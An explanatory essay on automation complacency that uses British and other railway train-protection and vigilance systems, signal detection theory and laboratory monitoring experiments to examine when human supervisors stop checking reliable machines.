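# Automation complacency, train drivers and the case for injected test faults

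## How train protection and vigilance devices share the work with the driver

Automation complacency means checking an automated system less than its actual failure rate and the stakes warrant. It can affect anyone who supervises equipment that nearly always works, such as a pilot using autopilot, a train driver with automatic brakes, or a clerk who signs off an AI system's output. Railways have had longer than most industries to learn about it. British main lines have had cab warnings backed by an automatic brake since the 1950s. Some railways also test whether drivers respond to signals by setting them to stop without notice.

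Two other terms are closely related to complacency. Automation bias means following a machine's wrong advice (a commission error) or missing a problem because the machine did not flag it (an omission error). The vigilance decrement is the decline in a person's detection of rare signals as a watch goes on. It can occur without automation, as in a lookout watching an empty sea. Berdal, Gadmer and Richard note in *Towards cooperative management of fatigue and vigilance in railway operations* that researchers had measured it by 1948. Unlike the vigilance decrement, complacency can affect an alert driver in the first minutes of a shift.

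### Signals and stopping distance

If a passenger train's brakes slow it by 0.7 metres per second every second, a plausible rate, it needs about 1,430 metres to stop from 100 mph (44.7 metres per second). This distance is the square of the speed divided by twice the braking rate. Drivers can seldom see that far along the track, so a driver who waited to see the train ahead before braking would usually hit it.

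Fixed signals, the lamps or arms beside the line, give the driver information about track that is still out of sight. The railway divides the line into sections and normally admits only one train to each at a time. A train standing in a section keeps the signal at its entrance red. Near Elstow in Bedfordshire on 19 June 2026, a train passed a red signal at 58 mph while the track beyond it was occupied by a train that had stopped unexpectedly, according to White, in *Interim report released on Elstow train collision in Bedfordshire*. A driver travelling at speed cannot stop at a red signal after first seeing it, so the signal before it shows yellow to warn that the next one is red. Many busy lines add a double yellow one signal earlier. Yellow, double yellow and red are called restrictive signals because they require the driver to slow down or stop.

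A signal passed at danger, or SPAD, happens when a train passes a stop signal without authority or, on lines with in-cab signalling, runs beyond the limit shown on the cab display. *Rail safety April 2024 to March 2025* (2025), from Britain's rail regulator, the Office of Rail and Road (ORR), reports 305 SPADs on the mainline that year, up from a low of 203 in the pandemic year of 2020–21. This count does not give an error rate, because it leaves out the red signals at which drivers stopped.

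This example applies to all the equipment described below. A train is running at 100 mph towards a yellow signal. A red signal stands a mile beyond it, and another train is crossing a junction past the red. At full speed the mile takes 36 seconds, and the driver must start braking within about four seconds of passing the yellow to stop in time. With no equipment in the cab, the train will brake only if the driver sees the yellow, remembers what it means and applies the brakes.

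### A warning the driver must acknowledge

Britain's Automatic Warning System (AWS) adds a sound and a button. The Rail Safety and Standards Board (RSSB) describes the system in its *AWS and TPWS Handbook* (2015) for drivers and signallers. The train passes over a permanent magnet and then an electromagnet, both in the middle of the track and normally 180 metres before the signal. If the signal is green, the electromagnet has current and a bell rings in the cab, while at any other colour it has no current and a horn sounds.

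The driver then has two to three seconds to press the button. Pressing it silences the horn, keeps the brakes off and turns a black disc on the desk (the "sunflower") yellow and black as a reminder. If the driver doesn't press it in time, the emergency brake comes on.

In the example, the horn sounds about four seconds before the train reaches the yellow signal. If the driver has collapsed and doesn't press the button, the train stops well short of the red. If the driver presses it, AWS does nothing more until the next pair of magnets, and the train will stop at the red only if the driver brakes.

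If the driver presses the button at the yellow but does not brake, the horn sounds again 180 metres before the red. The sound is the same because AWS has one warning for double yellow, yellow and red. If the driver presses again without braking, the train passes the red signal at full speed. AWS can do little to protect the approach after the yellow, because even if the driver misses the second press, the emergency brake would come on 90 metres before the signal at best. At the braking rate assumed here, the train would run about 1,300 metres past it.

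The equipment can fail in two ways. If the electromagnet loses its current, the driver hears a horn at a green signal, which is a nuisance but safe. If the magnets are missing, the cab stays silent. In *Assessing the Human Factors risks in extending the use of AWS*, McLeod, Walker and Mills worked through twenty situations, drawn largely from talks with drivers. One was this silent failure, in which the driver expects a warning that never comes and starts braking late, an omission error in a cab with very simple automation.

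The designers seem not to have worried that a driver might silence the horn and carry on. McLeod and colleagues quote the railway author Vaughan on the 1936 forerunner of AWS: "No-one ever thought that the driver would ignore the warning." Their own survey of 277 British drivers suggests how this happens, as 155 (56%) said they had at some time cancelled a warning "automatically", most of them only a few times. In a small set of recordings from the train, on seven of eleven occasions the driver was already pressing the button before the horn began, presumably on seeing the magnet ahead. When the driver waited for the horn, he or she pressed the button after 0.60 seconds on average.

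The recordings cover only eleven horns from one snapshot of driving, so they cannot show how common the habit is. They do show that a driver can press too early to be responding to the horn. An unthinking press is not always followed by an error. On five of the eleven occasions the driver accelerated during or after cancelling, but McLeod and colleagues regard most such behaviour as legitimate, since a horn does not always require braking.

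British railways extended AWS from signals to speed restrictions and some level crossings, using the same horn and disc for all of them. In one of the twenty situations, a driver cancels a horn for an unusual yellow signal and shortly afterwards another for a speed limit that trains on that stretch never reach. The disc now stands for both warnings, and a driver who connects it with the speed limit will not brake for the red signal ahead. McLeod and colleagues call this a mode error, in which the driver cancels the warning correctly but misreads the circumstances. Industry records for 1996 to 2002 fit this account, since failure to respond to a cautionary signal was the most common cause of a SPAD.

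### Braking at selected signals

The Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS), which British railways began fitting widely in 2000, brakes the train even if the driver has acknowledged a warning. It uses loops between the rails that transmit to an aerial under the train. One set of loops is at the signal and is switched on only while the signal is red. If a train crosses these loops without authority, TPWS applies the emergency brake.

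A second set, on the approach to some signals, detects trains going too fast to stop. The first of its two loops starts a timer on the train, and the brakes come on if the train reaches the second loop before the timer runs out. The distance between the loops sets the speed limit. With a one-second timer and loops 30 metres apart, any train above 30 metres per second (67 mph) would trigger the brakes. Freight trains brake less well, so their timers run longer, which lowers the triggering speed by 20%.

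In the example, the driver has silenced the horn twice and is still at 100 mph. At a signal with both sets of loops, the train trips the overspeed loops and the brakes come on automatically. The train may still pass the red signal. RSSB states that the purpose of TPWS is to limit the consequences of a SPAD by stopping the train before the point of conflict, here the junction. Whether it does depends on the speed, the slope, the distance to the junction and wheel grip. TPWS does not intervene when the driver brakes in good time, so the driver does not notice it.

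TPWS also leaves gaps, because railways fit it according to risk, chiefly at signals that protect junctions and crossing movements. At other red signals the driver may have only AWS. When an AWS electromagnet fails, the driver gets an unnecessary horn, but when a TPWS loop fails, the train detects nothing, just as at a green signal. The on-board equipment tests itself when a driver opens the cab, but this test does not check the loops on the track.

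When TPWS applies the brakes, the standard control panel flashes a light but makes no sound, and the driver uses the same button to acknowledge both TPWS and AWS. In another situation that McLeod and colleagues analysed, a driver passes a red signal, overlooks the light, assumes that AWS has braked the train for no reason, resets the equipment and sets off again towards the danger. A later version of the panel has separate lights and a spoken message that tells the driver to contact the signaller.

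Britain chose TPWS as a stopgap. The regulator, ORR, explains in *Signalling system evolution and historical context* that full protection across the network was too expensive, and that a joint inquiry by Lord Cullen and Professor Uff then recommended a cheaper system for ten years at most. TPWS should have been withdrawn by 2009, but it is still in use and ORR expects it to last many more years. ORR reports that serious SPADs and the overall risk from SPADs have fallen greatly since TPWS was introduced.

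### Continuous supervision

Automatic train protection (ATP) supervises the whole approach, while TPWS checks only a few places along it. *On Safer Tracks* (2026), from the Indian government's press bureau (PIB), explains step by step how India's version, Kavach, works. Radio tags on the track give the train its position. Equipment beside the line collects the state of the signals, points and track sections ahead, works out how far the train may safely go, and sends that limit, called the movement authority, to the train by radio. An onboard computer then calculates a braking curve, which is the highest speed at each location from which the train can still stop in time.

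The calculation is based on the stopping-distance formula, rearranged to give speed. If the brakes can slow the train by *b* metres per second every second and the stopping point is *s* metres away, the highest safe speed in metres per second is the square root of 2*bs*. With the figures used above, this gives 100 mph at 1,430 metres from the red signal, 59 mph at 500 metres and 26 mph at 100 metres. Real systems add margins for gradients and for the time the brakes take to take effect.

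In the example, the driver sees the target speed and distance on a screen and still brakes by hand. If the driver brakes too late or not at all, the equipment applies the brakes and the train stops before the red signal. Pressing a button without thinking does not carry the same risk as it does with AWS, because acknowledging a warning does not lift the speed limit that the equipment enforces.

The European Train Control System (ETCS) is the European standard for this kind of equipment. According to *Signalling system evolution and historical context*, its weak point is the data entered about the train, including its weight, its length and above all its braking capability. If the braking rate entered is too low, the train slows too early and the line loses capacity. Entering too high a rate is dangerous. Suppose the computer has 0.7 m/s² and the true rate is 0.5. At 500 metres from a red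 signal it will permit 59 mph, but the train needs 700 metres to stop from that speed, so it will run 200 metres past the signal with the equipment working as designed. The regulator singles out freight trains, whose make-up changes from trip to trip. A driver who relied on the screen in that case would be making a commission error, and little in the cab would reveal it until the train failed to slow as expected.

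Positive train control is the American counterpart. A 2008 federal law defines it as a system that must prevent collisions between trains, derailments from excessive speed, entry into work zones without permission, and movement through a switch in the wrong position. The common designs combine satellite positioning, a track database on the locomotive and radio messages from the control centre. The computer warns the engineer (the American term for the driver) as the train nears its limit, and brakes if the engineer does not. At the red signal in the example, the engineer and the computer divide the work as they do under ETCS.

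### Trains that drive themselves

The driver still drives under ATP, whereas automatic train operation (ATO) takes over some or all of the driving. Railways classify the level of automation by grade of automation (GoA). GoA1 is manual driving protected by ATP. At GoA2 the equipment starts, drives and stops the train while a driver sits in the cab and watches. GoA3 has no driver in the cab but keeps an attendant on board, and GoA4 needs no staff on the train.

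For complacency, the important boundary is between GoA2 and GoA3. *Evaluating train drivers' performance to inform the development of automatic train operation* (Cogan, Bosch and colleagues, 2025) places responsibility for safety with the driver at GoA2 and with the system from GoA3 upwards. A GoA2 driver is therefore fully responsible for a task that a machine performs. Main lines are also moving towards GoA2. Thameslink has run ATO through central London since 2018, with ETCS providing train protection, and Berdal and colleagues expect railways to use GoA2 in the near future because trains on open lines still meet events that need a person.

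At GoA2, the driver does not have to act on the red signal in the example. The ATO brakes while the driver watches the speed fall. If the ATO fails to brake, the ATP does, so the train brakes even if the driver is daydreaming. The driver's attention matters for hazards that neither system has information about, such as a fallen tree or a person on the track. Slippery rails are a harder case because ATO typically brakes later and harder than a human driver to fit more trains onto the line, which leaves less spare stopping distance when the wheels lose their grip. The regulator wants the industry to find ways for ATO to allow for this.

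### Present, awake, and aware of the signal

Vigilance devices monitor the driver, whereas the equipment described so far responds to signals and speed. At a green signal, AWS sounds a bell that the driver does not have to acknowledge, and ATP does not brake a train that is within its limits. On a run of green signals, a driver could therefore be unconscious for miles before either system acted. PIB reports that all Indian locomotives have vigilance devices, and most European countries require something similar.

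The oldest kind is the dead man's pedal, which the driver must hold down. If the driver's foot comes off, the brakes come on after a few seconds. The weight of a sleeping driver's leg may be enough to hold the pedal down, and so may a block of wood, as Railway News' *The Ultimate Safety Net* (2025) points out. The pedal can therefore show little more than that the driver is present.

Timed vigilance devices show a light or sound a buzzer at intervals, and the driver must press a button, or release the pedal and press it again, within a few seconds. If the driver does nothing, the device sounds a louder alarm and then applies the emergency brake. Some designs vary the interval so that the driver cannot fall into a rhythm. Others restart the timer whenever the driver touches the power handle, the brake or the horn, so a busy driver hears no buzzer. The manufacturer Alstom developed a system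 of this kind for trams, with a filter to stop the driver from resetting the timer by repeating one command. Drivers normally coast to save energy, and because they give no commands while coasting, the ordinary vigilance device takes over again at those times.

A timed response is better evidence that the driver is awake, but relying on it means assuming that a driver who is acting is also alert. Berdal and colleagues report that studies of the French and German devices rejected this assumption because drivers could carry out basic actions in a state of very low vigilance. Newer systems try to measure the driver's state more directly, with cameras that follow the eyes and eyelids or with heart rate sensors. These may well detect sleepiness earlier, but they would still not detect when a wide-awake driver is thinking about something else.

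No vigilance device checks whether the driver has understood a signal. In the example, a driver who has misread the yellow can answer every buzzer on time and still run through the red. The AWS button comes closer because it is linked to a signal, but the driver presses the same button for a yellow light, a red light and a speed restriction, so the press doesn't show which of them the driver has seen. Separate buttons for yellow and red would give some indication. With the current equipment, the best evidence that a driver has understood a yellow signal is that the train begins to slow down for the red one, and neither AWS nor a vigilance device checks for that.

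## Why people stop checking a machine that seldom fails

The best-known account of why people supervise machines badly comes from process plants, where a computer keeps temperatures and flows steady and a human operator steps in when something goes wrong. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that designers automate because they regard the operator as unreliable, then leave the operator with the tasks they could not work out how to automate. Those tasks are mostly watching for the automation to fail and taking over when it does.

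Taking over from a machine is hard. Manual skill fades without use, so an operator who has watched a machine for years may handle the controls like a beginner and set the process swinging around its target. The operator also needs to know what state the plant is in. Bainbridge notes that manual operators might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour early to get a feel for it, but someone answering an alarm can't do that. Takeovers also tend to happen when something is already wrong, so they require more skill than usual.

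Bainbridge drew on Mackworth's vigilance experiments to argue that even a highly motivated person cannot watch a source effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. An alarm therefore has to monitor the source, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working. Making the operator keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in, much as some British drivers cancel the AWS horn without registering the warning.

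Even an attentive operator may be unable to judge what the computer is doing. Plants install computers because computers make decisions faster than people and take more into account, so the operator cannot check each decision in real time and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Train drivers are in a similar position with ETCS, since they do not recalculate braking curves in the cab. Bainbridge wrote that the human monitor "has been given an impossible task" if the computer was installed because human judgement was not good enough for the job.

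*Ironies of Automation* is a short argument based on a few studies, and "impossible" is a strong word for the decline that the vigilance experiments measured. Sharpe (2025) goes further in *The Sustained Attention Paradox*, arguing that perfect sustained attention is theoretically impossible for humans. That may well be right, but it only rules out a supervisor who never misses a failure. A supervisor could still miss 5% of failures or 95%, and that difference matters a great deal for safety.

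Bainbridge's remedies included automation that fails obviously, a short spell of hands-on control in each shift, and simulator practice. She thought it would be a mistake to make the computer fail more often, because the operator would stop trusting it, although artificially raising the signal rate is often suggested as a cure for poor vigilance. She cited a study by Ephrath in which computer assistance made performance worse, because operators made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their work. Her objection clearly applies to a computer that actually becomes less reliable, but less clearly to staged faults, such as marked defective parts that a factory puts on the line and later removes.

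### Where the attention goes

In Bainbridge's account, operators stop paying attention because nothing happens. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments and concluded that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for an operator's attention and the operator favours the manual tasks. This is understandable, because neglecting a manual task soon causes problems, while neglecting an automated one usually doesn't.

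Experience then strengthens the habit. Suppose a machine fails once in 10,000 decisions and the operator skips 1,000 checks. There is a 90% chance that none of those checks would have caught a failure, so the operator will probably conclude that skipping is harmless. If the machine failed once in 100 decisions, skipping 1,000 checks would let through about ten failures, and the operator would probably hear about some of them.

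This kind of learning does not require a careless attitude. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000) describes a neural network simulation that reproduces the basic complacency effect, as well as the effects of varying the machine's reliability and of handing control back to the operator from time to time. This doesn't prove that people work the same way, but it does show that the effect can occur without laziness.

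Parasuraman and Manzey also attributed complacency and automation bias to overtrust, meaning more trust than the machine's performance deserves. In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) contrast this with an older explanation, that people save effort by relying on the machine's output, or its silence, instead of looking for themselves. Jovchevski and colleagues call automation bias weak when a person never consults the available contrary evidence, and strong when the person sees that evidence and follows the machine anyway. They think the weak form resembles complacency. Making the evidence easier to look at might help someone who does not look, but would do little for someone who looks and still defers to the machine.

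Train drivers may also stop checking because their job demands too little of them. Mark Young, an inspector at Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch, sets out this underload account in *Automation and mental workload*, a paper from the European Union's railway agency, ERA. He argues that when demand stays very low, operators' capacity for attention shrinks, and a sudden problem then demands more attention than they have left. He applies this to a London Underground train that ran between two stations in 2018 with ten doorways open. A door fault had suddenly raised the operator's workload after a long stretch of automatic running.

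The two accounts suggest opposite remedies. If other tasks draw attention away from the automation, the railway should remove those tasks, whereas an underloaded driver needs more to do, and Young suggests spells of manual control. Underload seems the better explanation for a GoA2 driver between stations, who has little to do except watch. Competition between tasks cannot be the whole explanation, because a review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Jovchevski and colleagues, found automation bias in people who had only one task.

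### Rare checks as a sensible choice

The engineering psychologist Neville Moray disagreed with all of these accounts that the missing checks are a fault. He argued that a sensible person with other things to do will seldom look at a source of information that is nearly always in order, and so will sometimes miss a failure. *Complacency*, an article by the aviation safety consultancy Aerossurance, quotes Moray and Inagaki's warning from 2000 that "so-called complacent behaviour may rather be the fault of poor systems design".

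A simple model gives a sensible interval between checks. Suppose each check takes effort *c*, failures arrive at a rate λ per minute, and an unnoticed failure does damage *h* per minute until the next check, with effort and damage measured in the same units. If the operator checks every *T* minutes, a failure goes unnoticed for *T*/2 minutes on average, so effort and damage together average *c*/*T* + λ*hT*/2 per minute. This total is smallest when *T* is the square root of 2*c*/(λ*h*).

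Suppose each look counts as a loss of 1 unit and each minute of an unnoticed failure as a loss of 50. To keep the total loss lowest, the operator should look every 2 minutes if the machine fails every 100 minutes on average, and every 20 minutes if it fails every 10,000. With the more reliable machine, the average failure goes unnoticed for 10 minutes instead of 1, but failures are 100 times rarer, so the damage from unnoticed failures falls from 0.5 units a minute to 0.05. An investigator who saw only one of those 10-minute failures might well call the operator complacent.

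The model leaves out deadlines. A driver at 100 mph who has about four seconds to start braking gains nothing from looking every 20 minutes, however rarely the equipment fails. The model also leaves out harm to anyone other than the person checking. A clerk who approves an AI system's output saves a few minutes by skipping a check, but a wrong decision may harm someone else. The clerk's rate of checking could therefore be optimal for the clerk and still be complacent, given the stakes for everyone else.

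People who sample optimally still miss some failures, so a miss alone doesn't show complacency. A researcher has to record how often people check the machine, for example by tracking their eyes or logging when they open the underlying data. The researcher then compares that with the best rate, given the machine's true failure rate, the effort of checking and the harm a missed failure would do. People are complacent if they check less often than the best rate. Optimal samplers should also check more often when the stakes rise, and should get closer to the best rate with experience.

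Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) made a comparison of this kind in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*. They worked out the optimal sampling strategy for a flight simulation with several tasks, one of them automated, and applied it to data from earlier experiments. People with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than the others, but became more efficient over time. Bagheri and Jamieson judged that this improvement did not fit complacency, which should get worse as trust builds.

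The result does not fully support Moray either, because the optimal monitoring strategy in that task was the same however reliable the automation was. The participants look more like people still learning a task than like careless or ideal monitors.

When people do check too little, the remedy depends on the reason. In a 2012 paper described by Aerossurance, Gemma Innes-Jones proposed replacing the label "complacency" with two narrower ideas: failing to perceive a risk, and perceiving it but tolerating it. Better information about the failure rate should help operators who don't perceive the risk, but it would not help those who know the rate and accept the risk.

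### Sensitivity and criterion

The evidence of a failure is often unclear, although the discussion so far has assumed that checking always reveals one. The checker then has to decide whether an odd reading or a strange sentence is an error. Signal detection theory describes such decisions. It treats the evidence on each occasion as a single number, which varies at random but tends to be higher when a signal (here, a machine error) is present. The checker reports an error when the number exceeds a threshold, called the criterion. *Beyond detection rate*, which applies the theory to the vigilance decrement, lists the four possible outcomes: a hit, a miss, a false alarm, and a correct rejection, when the checker rightly reports nothing.

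Maniscalco, Charles and Peters (2024), in *Optimal metacognitive decision strategies in signal detection theory*, call the distinction between sensitivity and criterion setting central to the theory. Sensitivity is how well the checker can tell errors from correct outputs. In the simplest version of the theory, errors and correct outputs produce bell curves of equal width, and sensitivity, written *d′*, is the distance between their peaks in standard deviations. Researchers calculate it from the hit rate *H* and the false alarm rate *F* as *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*), where *z* converts a proportion into standard deviations. A checker with 84% hits and 16% false alarms has a *d′* of about 2.

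The criterion is a matter of policy, and *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* notes that people can adjust it to suit the payoffs. The best place for it also depends on prevalence, *p*, the share of outputs that really contain an error. Measured from the peak of the correct outputs, the criterion that minimises the expected cost is

*d′*/2 + (1/*d′*) × ln[ (1 − *p*)/*p* × (cost of a false alarm)/(cost of a miss) ].

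As *p* falls, (1 − *p*)/*p* grows and the criterion rises. The checker should require stronger evidence before reporting an error, because almost everything that looks slightly wrong is fine. The table shows the effect for a checker with a *d′* of 2 when a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm.

| Machine failure rate | Correct outputs flagged | Miss rate | Undetected failures per million decisions |
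|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 58% | 1.4% | 1,380 |
| 1% | 16% | 15.7% | 1,570 |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 56% | 560 |
| 0.01% | 0.05% | 90% | 90 |

This checker examines every output with the same sensitivity, yet still misses 90% of the errors once they are rare enough, so a high miss rate does not prove inattention. Someone who signs without looking gets no evidence, so their sensitivity is zero. Asking checkers to be more suspicious lowers their criterion for reporting an error, so they catch more errors and raise more false alarms, but it cannot help someone who hasn't looked.

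Real checkers also have to learn the right criterion from experience. *Reconciling Signal-Detection Models of Criterion Learning with the Generalized Matching Law* concerns experiments in which people learn it from the rewards that follow their answers. A person supervising a reliable machine gets very little such feedback and may never learn of an error they missed.

### When a better machine makes the whole less safe

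The theory of complacency often comes with a stronger claim, that improving a machine can make the machine and its supervisor together less safe. If the machine fails on a share *f* of decisions, and the supervisor misses a share *m*(*f*) of those failures, which may vary with *f*, then undetected failures per decision are *f* × *m*(*f*). Improving the machine therefore makes the two together less safe only if *m* rises by a larger factor than *f* falls.

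If the machine's failure rate *f* falls from 1% to 0.01% while the share of failures the human misses rises from 0.5% to 50%, the two hundredfold changes cancel out, so 50 failures per million decisions still go undetected. If the human misses more than 50%, more failures go undetected than before, and the more reliable machine is more dangerous.

The miss rate cannot exceed 100%, which limits how much damage complacency can do. If the human was already missing 2% of failures, the old machine and its checker let through 200 failures per million. The improved machine lets through at most 100 per million, even if nobody checks its output. A hundredfold improvement can let more failures through only if the human was previously catching more than 99% of them.

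Smaller improvements in reliability can more easily increase undetected failures. In the table, when the failure rate falls from 10% to 1%, undetected failures rise slightly, from 1,380 to 1,570 per million, although the checker's criterion is ideal at both rates. With the less reliable machine, the checker flagged outputs so readily that it caught nearly every error but also flagged more than half of all correct outputs. The total of misses and false alarms, weighted as the checker weights them, still falls by about half with the better machine. Undetected failures can therefore increase without any complacency.

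*Valley of Dangerous Complacency*, an entry by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky on Arbital, a website about AI safety and mathematics, illustrates the claim with a robotic car. If the car decides correctly 99% of the time, the driver has to grab the wheel every day and so stays alert and in practice. At 99.99%, the driver has to intervene on only one day in 100, gets bored, loses skill and eventually crashes. At 100%, the driver can safely relax. The valley is the middle range, where the driver stops paying attention to a car that still needs supervision.

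These figures imply about 100 decisions a day. If the driver of the 99.99% car has stopped watching altogether, the car crashes about once in 100 days. The 99% car fails about once a day, so it is safer only if its driver corrects more than 99 of every 100 failures. If that driver misses 0.5% of them, the car crashes about once in 200 days. The valley then ends at a failure rate of 0.005% (1% × 0.5%), below which the better car is safer even if its driver never watches.

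The valley can therefore exist, but only for supervisors who start out extremely good at catching errors. A driver with both hands on the wheel of a car whose errors are visible could plausibly be that good, but this is much less plausible for a person checking text for subtle mistakes, who probably misses more than 1% of them from the start.

The "autopilot problem" is the broader argument that the overseer of a nearly flawless system stops making basic checks, loses the skill to do the task by hand, and has little idea what is going on when the system finally fails. By this argument, a system that fails 10% of the time may be safer to oversee, because the overseer will watch it closely and understand it. But a system that fails 0.01% of the time fails a thousand times less often, so the overseer of the worse system would have to catch more than 99.9% of its failures to make it the safer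 of the two.

Loss of skill strengthens the argument, because a person can notice a failure and still mishandle it. If a pilot misses 10% of autopilot failures and mishandles 5% of the rest, 14.5% are missed or mishandled. If lack of practice raises the mishandled share to 40%, the total rises to 46%, even though the pilot is just as attentive. The failures that remain in a reliable machine may also be harder to spot, since engineers tend to fix the obvious ones first. Bainbridge described how automatic control can hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the process is beyond control.

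The supervisor's errors may also coincide with the machine's. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) argues that even a modestly accurate AI agent can greatly reduce the overall failure rate if its errors correlate only weakly with those of the human working beside it. When the same cases mislead both, the human's general error rate understates *m*, which covers only the cases the machine gets wrong.

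Stories of pilots who crashed after an autopilot failed, or of drivers whom satellite navigation sent to the wrong country, cannot show that overall safety fell, because people also crash and get lost without automation. The same doubt applies to the claim, sometimes made, that people proofread best with about two errors on a page. A proofreader who misses 10% at that rate leaves 0.2 errors per page. If the text started with one error every four pages, the proofreader would have to miss 80% to leave as many. To show that a more reliable machine made things worse, a researcher would have to compare undetected failures on the same task at two levels of machine reliability. Showing that automation was a mistake from the start would require a comparison with people doing the task unaided.

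## Laboratory experiments on monitoring automation

The first well-known monitoring experiment, the psychologist Norman Mackworth's clock test, involved no automation. British radar operators in the Second World War missed more echoes the longer they were on watch, and Mackworth built a laboratory version of their job to study the decline. His test, published in 1948, used a blank dial with one pointer that jumped a step every second. Occasionally it jumped two steps, and the person watching had to press a key. The watch lasted two hours, and each half hour contained 12 double jumps among about 1,800 movements.

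People missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half hour and 26% to 28% in each later half hour. Nearly all of the decline came early, which fits the half-hour limit that Bainbridge took from these experiments. But people still caught almost three-quarters of the jumps at the end, so the vigilance decrement alone can't easily explain a supervisor who misses most failures.

Psychologists disagree about the cause of the decrement. One proposal, from 1997, was that people stop making an effort and carry on mindlessly. Grier, Warm and colleagues (2003), in *The Vigilance Decrement Reflects Limitations in Effortful Attention, Not Mindlessness*, tested it with questionnaires on workload and stress and concluded that watching is hard work that people cannot sustain. This is hard to reconcile with Young's underload account, in which a quiet cab demands too little of the driver. It also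 suggests that telling someone who is tired from monitoring to concentrate will not help much.

The clock test cannot show complacency, because the watcher has no automation to rely on. To study complacency, the experimenter has to add automation that detects most of the signals but sometimes misses one.

### Constant and variable reliability

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports two experiments on monitoring automation with 40 people. An earlier report, *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), describes the main design in detail. Twenty-four adults aged 19 to 43 used a desktop flight simulation that showed three tasks at once. They kept a drifting target in the centre of a window with a joystick, switched pumps on and off to hold two fuel tanks at a set level, and watched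 four temperature and pressure gauges.

The computer helped only with the gauges. Sixteen times in every ten minutes, one of the pointers shifted away from the middle of its scale, which counted as a malfunction. The automation usually detected the shift, lit a red warning and corrected the pointer within four seconds. When it missed a shift, the green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press a key before the malfunction cleared by itself.

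The automation's reliability was constant for half of the participants. For six of them, it caught 14 of the 16 malfunctions in every ten-minute block (87.5%), leaving two for the human, and for the other six it caught nine (56.25%), leaving seven. For the remaining twelve participants, the reliability alternated between these two levels every ten minutes. Averaged over two blocks, the constant and variable groups therefore had equally reliable automation. Everyone did four half-hour sessions, and the experimenters switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes.

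The two groups did about equally well in the first ten minutes, but in every later block the people with variable automation caught significantly more of the malfunctions the computer missed. After the fourth block they were catching over 80%, while detection in the constant group stayed low. The averages usually quoted are 82% for variable reliability and 33% for constant. When the automation shut down, the constant group improved but still did not catch up.

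The comparison between the two constant groups is less well known, but it is the kind of test the "valley" argument needs, because both groups did the same task at different levels of machine reliability. Parasuraman and colleagues were surprised to find no significant difference in how well the two groups detected failures. If the miss rate really was the same, the more reliable machine was proportionally safer, since it left the operator two malfunctions per block to catch instead of seven. With six people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference, but nothing in the result suggests that the more reliable machine made the whole system less safe.

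The experiment supports a narrower claim than the one often drawn from it. People checked poorly when the machine's failure rate never changed, even when it was so unreliable that it missed seven faults in sixteen. Parasuraman and colleagues explained the result with an idea from the psychologist Ellen Langer, that people form a view of a device when they first encounter it and stop revising that view if the device keeps behaving in the same way. They also suggested that complacency could do harm at reliabilities of 99% or more, which they had not tested.

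### The pull of other tasks

In the second experiment, people had only the gauges to watch. Parasuraman and colleagues report that people then detected automation failures very efficiently, whether the automation's reliability was constant or variable. With the same kind of automation, monitoring was poor only when people also had to track a target and manage fuel.

The ten-second limit helps explain why. Suppose someone glances at the gauges at regular intervals and recognises any malfunction present at that moment. Looking every 12 seconds would catch 83% of malfunctions, and looking every 30 seconds would catch a third. The gap between the two groups could therefore come from a fairly small change in how often people look, and someone with nothing else to do could keep looking.

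The tasks also differed in what happened when a participant neglected them. If the participant ignored the joystick, the target visibly drifted off. A faulty gauge pointer, however, returned to normal after ten seconds even if the participant ignored it, much as it did when the automation corrected a fault. Participants therefore had little chance to learn how many malfunctions they were missing, and a missed malfunction had no consequences for the simulated aircraft.

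The instructions also encouraged participants to pay less attention to the gauges. The experimenters told them to focus on tracking and fuel because the monitoring task would be automated. They also warned that the automation was not completely reliable and that participants had to catch whatever it missed. A participant who looked at the gauges every half minute was arguably following these instructions.

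Moray's defence, that such people are making a sensible choice, fits these conditions quite well. But the variable group caught far more failures than the constant group and did no worse at tracking or fuel management. If looking at the gauges more often didn't hurt their performance on the other tasks, the constant group could have done the same, which counts against Moray's defence. However, small losses on those tasks might not have shown up in groups of twelve.

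Temporarily returning an automated task to the operator seems to improve monitoring. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, tested a computer that did this from time to time. Monitoring improved whether a preset model or the operator's own performance triggered the handover. This gives some experimental support to the periods of manual control that Bainbridge and Young recommended.

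The 1992 report also describes an experiment on resuming manual control. Twenty-four people did the three tasks manually for ten minutes. Eighteen of them then had one task automated for ten minutes before resuming it manually, and the cycle ran four times. The experimenters found no lasting loss of performance after people resumed manual control, although ten minutes is hardly long enough for a skill to fade. They had also introduced small irregularities in the automated task, such as a slow drift of the target, and asked about them afterwards. People reported half of the irregularities in tracking, 40% in gauge monitoring and 25% in fuel management. These figures probably understate how much people saw, because some may have noticed an irregularity and forgotten it before they were asked.

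### The lumberjack effect

Parasuraman's group varied how often the automation failed, while other researchers have varied how much of the job it does, called the degree of automation. A common scheme divides a job into four stages: collecting information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The degree of automation rises as the machine takes on later stages or does more within a stage. AWS mainly covers the first stage, while ATO covers all four for routine driving.

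The lumberjack effect is the idea that a higher degree of automation helps while it works but does more harm when it fails, just as a taller tree falls harder. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues summarise the meta-analysis behind this idea, which they published in 2014. It combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. More automation was associated with better routine performance and less workload, but also with worse performance after a failure and poorer situation awareness, meaning the operator's knowledge of what the system is doing.

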